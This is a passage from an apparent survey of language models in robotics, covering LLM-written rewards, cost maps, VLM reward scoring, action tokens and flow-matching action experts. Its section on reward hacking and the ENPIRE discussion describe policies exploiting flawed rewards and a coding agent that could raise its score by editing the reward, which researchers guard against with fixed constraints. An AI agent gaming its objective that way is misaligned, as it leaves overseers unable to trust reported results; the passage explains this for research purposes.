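Models that write similarly good first programs can differ widely in how well they improve them after feedback. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same functions and two rounds of feedback on five difficult tasks, including plugging in a USB-C cable. Claude Opus 5 at high effort raised its success rate from 41% to 81%, close to the 82% achieved by human-written programs. GPT-6 Astra started at 43%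 and reached only 48%. The models that improved most also wrote more new code, rather than mainly recombining the supplied functions.

The form of the feedback also mattered. In a separate test, the starting program succeeded 3% of the time. Success rose to 25% with a report on each whole attempt, 36% with a report on each movement, and 52% with a report on each meaningful step, such as locating an object. In a task that involved hanging up a wrench, agents that received only whole-attempt reports kept adjusting the final reach, although the error was an earlier misjudgement of where the wrench's ring was.

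### Contingencies that rehearsal doesn't cover

Rehearsing a program reduces some of the need to foresee problems, but only in situations that occur in the rehearsal. ASPIRE debugged each program on 15 arrangements of a task and then tested it on 50 others of the same kind. With Opus 4.6, its success rate was 72% on these rehearsed tasks and 31% on new, longer tasks for which it had to write programs without debugging them. The new tasks were also harder, so the lack of rehearsal explains only part of that gap. RHO rehearsed only on the ordinary versions of its household tasks, and its program succeeded in 45% of trials when the researchers swapped objects around or changed the instruction. Graph-as-Policy avoids much of this problem by requiring 3D models of all the objects and a known range of starting positions, which a factory can supply but a household kitchen usually can't.

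Contact between objects is also hard to plan for in code. According to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), code is discrete and symbolic, while physical execution is continuous and partly random. Fu and colleagues found programs brittle at tasks like inserting and pouring, which need constant correction. Graph-as-Policy inserted USB-C cables in 121 of 130 attempts, but the generated graph only determined when to call a ready-made module, which handled the correction and probed for the socket using force measurements.

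*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that a frozen program can run again with no further coding-model cost, so it is cheapest when the same job recurs often. When a task's course is hard to predict, preparing a program can lose its benefit. In *TAMPAgent* (2026), an agent required to use Graph-as-Policy during the task built one general-purpose graph for a single action and ran it up to 179 times per episode, choosing each action as it went.

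## Writing or supplying the objective: rewards, cost maps and value functions

A language model can write down what counts as a good outcome and let an optimiser or a learning algorithm find the movements, rather than writing a program that specifies each one. This is most useful when success is easy to recognise but the motion is hard to describe, as when a robot hand spins a pen between its fingers.

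### An objective for the mug

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, write the reward as a weighted sum of penalties:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the robot and the scene, and $a$ is the action. Each $r_i$ measures how far some quantity is from its target $\psi_i$, the function $n_i$ turns that difference into a penalty of zero or more, and $w_i$ sets how much the penalty matters. A reward for the mug can combine the earlier penalties for distance and tilt with a new one for the hand:

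$$R = -\big(w_1\lVert p_{\text{hand}}-p_{\text{mug}}\rVert + w_2\lVert p_{\text{mug}}-p_{\text{sink}}\rVert + w_3\,|\theta|\big)$$

with positions in metres and the tilt $\theta$ in radians.

The weights can change what the robot does. If $w_2 = 5$ and $w_3 = 0.1$, a mug lying on its side (a tilt of 1.57) adds 0.16 to the cost, the same as 3 cm of distance from the sink. An optimiser would then knock the mug over if that brought it 4 cm closer to the sink. If $w_3 = 2$ instead, the same tilt adds as much to the cost as 63 cm of distance.

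The hand term is easy to forget because the instruction doesn't mention the hand. Without it, every motion that doesn't touch the mug gets the same score, so an optimiser that looks only a moment ahead gets no signal to move the hand towards the mug. But the same term also means that once the mug is in the sink, the robot scores best by keeping its hand there, so it never lets go.

### From a sentence to a motion

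Yu and colleagues have GPT-4 write the reward in two steps, each with its own prompt. GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the desired motion in plain English, then turns this description into code that sets the weights and targets of ready-made reward terms.

Model-predictive control then finds the motion. At each step, the controller uses a physics simulator to search for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over a short horizon. It sends the robot the first action, observes the new state and plans again. If the mug slips, the controller can plan from the mug's new position without another call to the language model.

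The researchers tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a 20-joint hand. It solved 90% of them, while Code as Policies solved 50%. However, the comparison depended on the functions that Code as Policies could call. For the hand, these could move the palm, open or close all the fingers, and look up positions, which was enough to touch an object but not for many of the other tasks. Without the plain-English description, GPT-4 often wrote rewards for an open drawer but not for bringing the hand to the handle.

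People can also correct the motion as they watch it. Four instructions got the simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. Because the reward terms couldn't change over time, the researchers gave the hand a sequence of commands to put an apple in a drawer. Letting go of the mug would similarly need a separate command.

The system pushed and grasped objects on a real arm, but Yu and colleagues give no success rates for these tests. The simulator needed a 3D box around each object, which the software estimated from camera images. The researchers also had to add a term that favoured slow, steady movements, because the optimiser had found manoeuvres that the real hardware couldn't perform.

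### Eureka: searching for a better reward

Eureka removes the ready-made terms and lets GPT-4 write any reward function it likes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used it for reinforcement learning, where the reward trains a policy in advance. GPT-4 receives the task description and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available variables, such as the positions of the fingertips. The search then works as follows:

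1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. Each one that runs trains its own policy in simulation.
3. A separate measure of success, written by people, scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, then writes 16 more.

After five rounds, the system keeps the best function it found. The researchers ran the search five times per task, requiring up to 400 training runs.

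The summary in step 4, called reward reflection, shows why a reward is failing. In the mug task, the hand's distance from the mug might shrink early in training while the mug's distance from the sink never changes. GPT-4 could then add a reward for lifting the mug. When GPT-4 received only the success scores, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers on 29 tasks involving ten kinds of robot. Eureka did at least as well on 24 tasks (83%), and its average normalised improvement was 52%, even though the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards. Eureka also improved rewards that people had written. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

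The best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained further on the spinning sequence. A policy trained on the sequence from the start couldn't complete one cycle. Builders liked rewards for tasks that involve dexterity and contact, like this one, because the learning algorithm could find the finger movements through trial and error, without anyone demonstrating the motion or writing a "spin pen" function.

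Someone still has to define success for Eureka, and the definition can leave out things people care about. When Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's automatic summary with written human feedback on how a humanoid ran, most of 20 people preferred the resulting gait, although it was slower.

Text2Reward, another early system, also has a language model write a reward and trains a policy on it. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems improved their rewards in simulation, where attempts are quick. Eureka could run thousands a minute. But a policy trained this way may rely on friction or contact forces that the simulator gets wrong. DrEureka, a later version of Eureka, had a language model choose how much to vary the simulator's physics during training, to prepare the policy for a real robot, but it still stopped revising before the robot was deployed.

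### Cost maps and constraints

VoxPoser puts the objective directly into the space around the robot. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VoxPoser*, had GPT-4 write code that finds objects with a detector and fills in a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells. Some cells attract the hand and others repel it. For a path through cells $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the cost of the task is

$$F_{\text{task}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} V(p_j)$$

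where $V$ is the value of a cell. To pick up a mug beside a wine glass, the code would give high values to cells near the handle and low values to cells near the glass. Separate maps set the hand's rotation and speed and whether the gripper is open.

The planner gives attraction twice the weight of avoidance and searches for a path. Five times a second, the robot moves to the first point on the path and the planner then computes a new one. This loop needs no new output from GPT-4 because the code stays the same while the object positions are updated. If someone moves the mug, the attractive region moves with it.

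A map of attractive and repellent places doesn't describe what happens on contact. To open a door, for example, the robot has to press the handle down before pulling. For such tasks, VoxPoser can learn a model of how the scene responds to actions by trying small variations on its planned path, which wastes fewer attempts than moving at random.

*ReKep* (2024) instead writes constraints on keypoints, which are tracked points on the robot and the objects. It divides a task into stages, each with constraints that must hold at the end and others that must hold throughout. With points on the mug's handle, rim and base, the mug task could look like this:

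| Stage | True at the end | True throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Gripper is at the handle | None |
| Carry | Base is just above the bottom of the sink | Rim stays directly above the base |
| Release | Gripper is open and clear of the handle | Base stays where it is |

An optimiser finds hand movements that satisfy the constraints. Each stage has its own constraints, so the robot can stay close to the mug while carrying it and move away afterwards, which a single fixed sum didn't allow. Both VoxPoser and ReKep depend on perception. If the tracker mistakes the tap for the handle, the optimiser will move the gripper to the tap.

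### Scoring images

Reinforcement learning on a real robot needs a reward, but no simulator supplies exact object positions. One option is to have a model compare the camera image with the instruction and use their similarity as the reward. These scores are often noisy and depend heavily on the wording, according to *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025).

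It can be easier to say which of two images is better than to give either one a score. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) shows a VLM two images and asks it to describe how well each meets the goal, then to choose one. The choices train a reward model $r$. In the usual formula for learning from preferences, the probability of choosing image 1 over image 0 is

$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{r(1)}}{e^{r(0)} + e^{r(1)}}$$

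If the VLM rates an image of a mug above the sink as better than one of a mug on the counter, training raises the reward model's score for the first image relative to the second. The policy can then learn from the reward model without calling the VLM at every step.

A VLM can also estimate how much of a task is complete. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduces GVL, a method that prompts a VLM for a completion percentage for each frame of a video. GVL shuffles the frames because a model given them in order could simply output steadily rising numbers. Adding example videos with the correct percentages improves the estimates, even if the examples show a different task or a person instead of a robot.

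Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested how well VLMs score real robot attempts in *RoboReward*. They gave 22 models 2,831 videos with instructions and asked for a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Their own model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. Newer versions have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

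Training such a model requires examples of failure, but most robot datasets contain mainly successes. Lee and colleagues created more failures by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a mug in a sink becomes a failure if the instruction is "wipe the sink". When they trained a smaller version of the model without these artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

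The researchers then used the scores to train a real arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A gap of 0.24 points in average error accompanied a large difference in what the robot learned. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But a model with a low average error can still make large errors on a particular robot. GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.28 on one set of recordings to 1.37 on another. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes another weakness: rewording the instruction changes the reward for an identical attempt.

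### When the score rises and the task fails

Errors in a reward do more damage than errors in a report, because training searches for behaviour that scores well. A policy may exploit a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without finishing its task.

Suppose the reward for putting the mug in the sink is computed from images from a camera directly above the sink. A mug held 20 cm above the sink looks much the same in these images as one resting inside, so the policy can collect the full reward without putting the mug down, and more training would only make it better at holding the mug there.

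*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on an assembly task using only a VLM's rewards. The VLM often reported success before the task was complete. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never solved the task. The reward alone would have suggested that training was going well, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording a separate measure of success.

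Rewards written as code are easier to inspect than a VLM's scores, since a person can read the code and see that it never checks the mug's height. But reading the code won't reveal every way to exploit the reward, especially if the exploit relies on a simulator error.

### π\*0.6: learning from the robot's own attempts

Even an accurate reward at the end of an attempt doesn't show which actions helped. Physical Intelligence (2025) gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle.

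The company's model $\pi^*_{0.6}$ deals with this by learning a value function, the same kind of estimate of future reward that SayCan used. In $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) define the reward at step $t$ of an attempt that ends at step $T$ as

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

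where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. In an attempt that is certain to succeed, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value function is a separate network built on a small VLM, so it can use the images and the instruction to make its estimate.

The advantage measures whether a group of $N$ actions did better or worse than expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

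Here $V(o_t)$ is the value of the observation at step $t$. Suppose the value is −100 as the hand approaches the mug. Ten steps later the robot has a good grip and the value is −80, so the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, and the robot is ten steps ahead of expectations. If it has instead gripped the mug in a way that makes it hard to fit under the tap, the value might be −105 and the advantage −15, so the grasp counts as a mistake before the robot reaches the sink.

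The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA) with a separate motion generator. During training, it receives the text "Advantage: positive" with actions whose advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" with the rest. When it runs the robot, it always receives the positive label. The policy can therefore learn from bad attempts without being prompted to repeat them.

Amin and colleagues trained the model on demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections from people who took over when it made a mistake. Practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations of each task. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it succeeded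 97% of the time.

The robot improved without a simulator, but people still had to judge each attempt, step in when needed and reset the scene. Long tasks also took a lot of practice. Over two training rounds of 960 attempts each, the robot's speed at assembling boxes fell after the first and doubled only after the second.

### ENPIRE: coding agents run the practice

ENPIRE gives much of that work to coding agents. A person supplies a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. The agent writes code that tells them apart and code that resets the scene, and people check the results. One agent wrote a test for whether a zip tie was fastened that combines two camera views, because a single view could give false positives. Another agent's test for inserting a pin combined images with the gripper's height and the force on it. A second camera would also show that the mug was being held above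 the sink.

The reward and reset code then stay fixed while the agents try to improve the policy. The agents can change the training code, switch learning methods and study recordings of failures. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes the fixed parts as constraints on the experiment. Without these constraints, an agent could raise its score by editing the reward instead of improving the robot.

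Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting zip ties, but they count a trial as a success if the robot manages the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 44% of them would reach 99%. In practice the policy can react to its last failure, and recovering from failure is useful, but the 99% figure can't be compared directly with success rates for single attempts.

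Real robots were also much harder for the agents than simulated ones. All three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two of them failed on the real version, where friction and the block's movements varied from trial to trial. The agents used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, which are no longer the latest models.

More robots speed up the search. With eight robots instead of one, the time to learn pin insertion fell from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, as the agents copied successful changes from one another. But the number of tokens needed rose faster than the time fell, and each robot spent more of its time idle while the agents read logs and wrote code.

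It is less clear that agents make better research decisions than people. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes another system in which a language model manages training and testing but can't change the objective. The system lets the operator leave, but in the one series of policies Yu measured, it didn't choose better versions than a person did.

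## Producing actions as tokens, the way a model produces words

In most of the systems described so far, the language model supplies a plan, a location, a program or an objective, and other software turns it into movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the movement itself. The first VLAs were VLMs with almost no new components, trained to write each movement as a short string of numbers, much as they would write the answer to a question about a picture.

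### Encoding one movement by hand

An action for an arm usually has seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper. These numbers can take any value in a range, but a language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The simplest solution is to cut each range into equal bins and give each bin a token. With $B$ bins numbered from 0, a value $a$ between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ gets the token $k$, which later decodes to the middle of its bin, $\hat a$:

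$$\Delta = \frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{B}, \qquad k = \min\!\left(B-1,\ \left\lfloor \frac{a-a_{\min}}{\Delta} \right\rfloor\right), \qquad \hat a = a_{\min} + \left(k+\tfrac12\right)\Delta$$

Suppose the hand should approach the mug by moving 2 cm forward and 1 cm down while turning the wrist 5° with the gripper open. Position changes run from −5 to 5 cm, rotations from −15° to 15°, and the gripper from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), and each range is split into 256 equal bins. For the forward movement, the bin width $\Delta$ is 10/256 = 0.0390625 cm and (2 + 5)/0.0390625 = 179.2, so the token is 179. It decodes to the center of that bin, −5 + 179.5 × 0.0390625 = 2.012 cm.

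| Part of the action | Intended value | Token | Decoded value | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2 cm | 179 | 2.012 cm | 0.12 mm |
| Left | 0 cm | 128 | 0.020 cm | 0.20 mm |
| Up | −1 cm | 102 | −0.996 cm | 0.04 mm |
| Roll | 0° | 128 | 0.059° | 0.059° |
| Pitch | 0° | 128 | 0.059° | 0.059° |
| Yaw | 5° | 170 | 4.980° | 0.020° |
| Gripper | 1 | 255 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The model's whole output is "179 128 102 128 128 170 255". Each position is off by at most half a bin, or 0.2 mm, and a gripper has about a centimetre of clearance around a handle. But the errors can add up. No bin is centred on zero, so a hand that should not move sideways drifts 0.2 mm with each command, or about a centimetre over 50 commands. A closed-loop policy can correct this drift.

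### The training objective

Each moment of a demonstration supplies the camera images $I$, the instruction $\ell$ and the action that the robot performed, which becomes the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_7$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{7} \log p\,(z_j \mid I, \ell, z_1, \dots, z_{j-1})$$

The training objective is next-token prediction, the same one used to train language models on text. A demonstrated token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9.

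The loss treats the bins as unrelated words. If the correct token is 179, the loss penalises probability placed on token 180 as much as probability placed on token 20, although choosing 180 moves the hand 0.4 mm too far and choosing 20 puts it 6 cm off. Models can learn from the data which bins are neighbours, so this matters less than one might expect. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, found that adjacent bins end up with similar internal representations.

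Predicting actions as tokens also works when there is more than one good movement. Suppose half of the demonstrations carry the mug to the left of the tap and half to the right. A network that outputs a single number and learns to minimise its squared error will learn the average, which sends the mug straight into the tap. A model that assigns probabilities to tokens can give both sides a high probability and then pick one. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the action can match that choice.

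### What RT-2 gained from the web

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) applied this method to two VLMs, PaLI-X (5 or 55 billion parameters) and PaLM-E (12 billion). PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. For PaLM-E, they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens to represent actions. RT-2 outputs an eighth number to signal the end of a task, and the software restricts the model's output to valid action tokens whenever the prompt asks for an action.

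People collected the robot data by steering 13 robots through short tasks in an office kitchen over 17 months. Training on this data alone could make a model forget what it had learned from the web, so the researchers also trained on web images and text. Robot data made up about 50% of the training mix for PaLI-X and 66% for PaLM-E.

The RT-2 paper reports about 6,000 trials. Its main comparison is with RT-1, a 35-million-parameter policy trained on the same robot data but not built on a VLM.

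| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 with PaLI-X (55B) | RT-2 with PaLM-E (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unseen objects, easier | 31% | 70% | 84% |
| Unseen objects, harder | 43% | 62% | 76% |
| Unfamiliar kitchen sink | 26% | 63% | 36% |
| Understanding symbols | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| Reasoning | 16% | 46% | 43% |

In the symbol tests, the robot had to move objects to symbols that never appeared in the robot data, such as a printed number or a heart. The tests at the sink are most similar to the mug example because they included picking up a white mug and putting a drinks can in the sink.

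The VLMs made no difference on familiar tasks but helped when the robot had to work out what an unfamiliar word or object was. Most of that benefit came from the pretrained weights. On unseen objects, backgrounds and environments, a 5-billion-parameter model had an average success rate of 9% when trained from scratch and 42% when it started from PaLI-X. Including web data in the fine-tuning raised this only to 44%, but it raised the 55-billion-parameter model's average from 52% to 63%.

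RT-2 did not learn any new motions from the web data. It could carry a can to an unfamiliar symbol because it could already carry cans. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding, and grasping an object by a particular part. So it might well recognise an oddly shaped mug and put it in the sink, but it would probably do poorly if asked to hold the mug by the handle. In a separate pushing task, a smaller version found the right object, a pen, but let it roll off the table.

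RT-2 was also slow. The largest version was too big for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and returned one to three actions a second over the network. The 5-billion-parameter version returned about five a second.

### OpenVLA and the cost of adapting a policy

Researchers outside Google could not download or retrain RT-2. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open alternative with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment. The model divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions into bins. If the bins covered the full range instead, a single faulty recording with a 50 cm jump could extend the upper limit from 5 cm to 50 cm while the lower limit stayed at −5 cm. This would make the bins, and the largest possible rounding error, 5.5 times as big.

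Across 29 tasks on two types of robot, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than RT-2-X's. RT-2-X is a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 that also learned from Open X-Embodiment. The advantage came mainly from one robot, as the models did about equally well on the other. OpenVLA also had almost three times as many demonstrations, cleaner data and a second image encoder, so the result doesn't show that a smaller model is better. RT-2-X was better at tasks that relied on concepts from the web, which fits with its larger VLM and its continued training on web data.

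The original training run took 21,500 GPU-hours, but adapting the model to a new robot took much less compute. Retraining every weight on 10 to 150 demonstrations of a task took 5 to 15 hours on eight GPUs. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, took 10 to 15 hours on one GPU and succeeded in 68.2% of trials, compared with 69.7% for full retraining.

Tests of compressed versions of the model showed how much the control rate matters. On one type of GPU, an 8-bit version ran at 1.2 Hz and a 4-bit version at 3 Hz, while the robot's training data had been recorded at 5 Hz. The 8-bit version succeeded in 58.1% of trials and the 4-bit version in 71.9%, although both predicted the tokens in recorded data about equally well. The researchers therefore attributed the 8-bit version's lower success rate to its slower control rate.

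### Why plain bins fail at high control rates

OpenVLA predicts one action at a time and runs at about 6 Hz on a good consumer GPU. Robots that fold clothes with two arms often run at 50 Hz, and each action has 14 numbers, so one second of movement takes 50 × 14 = 700 tokens.

The larger problem is that most of these tokens carry almost no information. Suppose the tokens describe the hand's position within a range of one metre, so each bin is 3.9 mm wide. A hand moving at 10 cm per second covers 2 cm between commands at 5 Hz, so the token changes every time. At 50 Hz it covers 2 mm, so repeating the previous token is right about half the time. The model can reach a low loss by copying the previous token, without learning where the hand should go.

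In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a small model that had to draw a smooth curve through four points. They kept the curves the same and increased the number of time steps from 25 to 800. The error rose steeply until the model just repeated its first value.

Their solution, FAST, compresses a chunk of actions before turning it into tokens. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which is also part of JPEG image compression. The transform describes a sequence $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ as a sum of waves:

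$$C_k = s_k \sum_{n=0}^{H-1} a_n \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{H}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)k\right], \qquad s_0=\sqrt{1/H}, \quad s_{k>0}=\sqrt{2/H}$$

$C_0$ captures the overall level, $C_1$ captures the slowest change, and later coefficients capture faster changes. For a hand that moves steadily through the positions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, in normalised units, the coefficients are 0.5, −0.223, 0 and −0.016. FAST multiplies them by 10 and rounds, which gives 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, so two non-zero numbers are enough to describe the movement fairly closely.

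FAST then lists the slow components of every dimension first, so that the model settles the overall shape of the movement before its details. Finally, byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use to build words from common groups of letters, merges frequent combinations and runs of zeros into single tokens. The number of tokens for one second of movement then depends much less on the control rate:

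| Data | Numbers per action | Control rate | Plain bins | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 7 | 5 Hz | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 Hz | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 Hz | 140 | 28 |
| Folding T-shirts | 14 | 50 Hz | 700 | 53 |

Policies trained with FAST learned to clear tables and fold T-shirts, while those trained with plain bins made no progress at either task. A version of π0 that used FAST also matched the original π0, which generates continuous movements, after one-fifth as many GPU-hours of training.

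However, it needed about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with about 100 for the original, because it ran its full language model once for each of 30 to 60 tokens, while the original ran a much smaller network for ten steps. Pertsch and colleagues found that this delay slowed their tests but did not reduce success, since nothing moved while the robot waited. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), however, reported in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that the delay could cause a mismatch with the dynamics in the training data.

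Later work tried to make action tokens more compact and faster to generate. *FASTer* (2025), for example, uses a learned compressor and predicts tokens in blocks. But more accurate compression does not guarantee a better policy. In *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026), a method with smaller reconstruction errors led to a success rate 3 points lower than one with larger errors, apparently because its token sequences were harder to predict. This small difference reversed in one of three training runs.

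### Choosing skills in a simulated home

A language model can also act as a policy without writing tokens for motor commands. In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) replaced the word-predicting layer of LLaMA, an open language model, with one that chooses among 70 skills, such as picking up an apple or placing something in the sink. They also added a component that feeds in camera images. Their system, LLaRP, controls a simulated robot in unfamiliar houses. For the mug, it would output a series of skills much like SayCan's, but choose each one directly from what the camera had seen.

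LLaRP used reinforcement learning on 150,000 instructions, with rewards for completing tasks and subtasks, so it needed no demonstrations. Training changed only the parts added to the language model. LLaRP succeeded on 42% of 1,000 new tasks, compared with 25% for the best conventional network and 22% for ChatGPT, which planned without seeing images. A network with the same design but no language pretraining reached 17% and needed about ten times as much practice to converge.

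Freezing the model worked for LLaRP, but it has worked badly for policies that produce movements. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues got 0% success when they froze a VLM and trained only the parts that generated motion. A likely reason for the difference is that LLaRP only had to select the next skill. The simulator then applied the skill's result, so LLaRP never had to generate the movements for closing a gripper around a mug.

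### Writing a car's path as text

EMMA, a research model from the self-driving company Waymo, writes positions as ordinary decimal numbers instead of bins. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Gemini model to take camera images, a direction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and to write where the car should be over the next few seconds. In one example, it wrote 25 pairs of coordinates covering five seconds, starting 0.83 metres ahead of the car and ending 31.83 metres ahead. Other software would convert such a path into steering and acceleration.

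Plain text takes more tokens than special action tokens, but it lets the model use what it has learned about written numbers. The same model can also write out the positions of other vehicles or the shape of the road. When it described important objects, their behaviour and its own driving decision before writing the path, planning improved by 6.7% on Waymo's internal data.

On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, EMMA's predicted path was on average 0.32 metres from the human driver's. The same network without Gemini's pretrained weights was off by 0.37 metres, so pretraining helped only modestly. The test is weak because the car never drives along the predicted path and, as Hwang and colleagues note, a model can solve many of the scenes by extending the car's previous motion. They also list the lack of lidar and radar input and the model's speed as limitations. A version optimised for low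 delay processed three frames a second.

### The case for a single network, and its price

Hwang and colleagues argue that hand-designed interfaces between modules work poorly in new situations, because engineers have to decide in advance what information one module will pass to the next. If a module passes on only a point on the mug's handle, for example, the next module has no information about how the mug is tilted. A single network can use any detail in the image that helps predict the right movement.

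Training can also improve every part of such a network at once. When the model predicts a different movement from the one in a demonstration, the error adjusts the layers that choose the movement and, through them, the layers that interpret the image. When the OpenVLA researchers froze the image encoder during adaptation, success fell from 69.7% to 47.0%. They suspected that the encoder's original training had not captured enough spatial detail for precise control. Producing actions as tokens also let builders reuse existing software and hardware for training language models.

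The drawback is that the network has to learn skills from robot data, whereas in other arrangements engineers build them. A planner can add "open the dishwasher" to its list if someone supplies the skill, but RT-2 would need demonstrations of the movement. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* describes direct action output as the ideal for end-to-end learning, but still limited by a shortage of data.

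A single network is also harder to check. A person can read SayCan's scores or a generated program before the robot moves, but can't tell from "179 128 102 128 128 170 255" whether the model is reaching for the mug or the glass behind it. Brohan and colleagues trained a version of RT-2 to write a short plan before its action, such as which object it would pick up, though they gave only examples, without success rates. A written plan helps only if the movement follows it. Hwang and colleagues found that EMMA's explanations often agreed with its driving, but they could not guarantee this agreement.

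### Action tokens in 2026

Many current VLAs use action tokens for training and a separate motion generator, or action expert, to move the robot. The motion generator starts with random weights, and its early errors can damage what the VLM has learned. The VLM learns about movement more stably by predicting action tokens. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues train the VLM and the motion generator together but block the generator's error signals from reaching the VLM. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) calls this kind of training "token co-training" and notes that the robot discards the token predictions when it runs.

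Other models are trained in stages. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a model for laboratory robots, first trains the VLM on FAST tokens and then attaches the motion generator. *MolmoAct2* (2026) also starts with action tokens because they make large-scale training simple and stable.

Tokens may still be useful for running the robot too. Yi and colleagues compared binned and continuous outputs on the same underlying models. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, a policy that predicted all its binned values at once succeeded in 27.1% of trials, compared with 38.8% for the equivalent continuous policy. The gap came mainly from predicting the values independently, rather than from rounding. Independent predictions can combine parts of incompatible movements, such as the start of a path to the left of the tap and the end of one to the right. Giving the robot's observations more influence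 on the prediction raised the binned policy's success rate to 49.2%. Another binned version, which revised its tokens over several passes, reached 53.9%, compared with 52.7% for the best continuous policy. Both methods predict a whole chunk in parallel, which avoids the delay of writing an action one token at a time.

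## Attaching a separate motion generator to the language model

Most current VLAs avoid the delay of writing actions one token at a time by using an action expert, a smaller network attached to the VLM. The VLM processes the camera images and the instruction, and the expert uses the VLM's internal features to generate an action chunk. The expert produces all the numbers in the chunk together, and they are continuous, so they don't have to be rounded to bins. For "put the mug in the sink", one chunk might hold a second of hand and gripper movement.

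### Turning noise into a movement

Many action experts use flow matching, a variant of the diffusion method behind many image generators. The network learns to turn random numbers into a plausible movement. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take an action chunk $A$ from a demonstration, with the observation $o$ that goes with it.
2. Draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the chunk.
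3. Pick a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and mix the two: $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$.
4. Have the network predict the direction from the noise to the demonstrated chunk, $A - \epsilon$.

The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o, \tau) - (A - \epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

To move the robot, the software starts from fresh noise at $\tau = 0$ and takes several steps of size $\delta$ in the predicted direction:

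$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, o, \tau)$$

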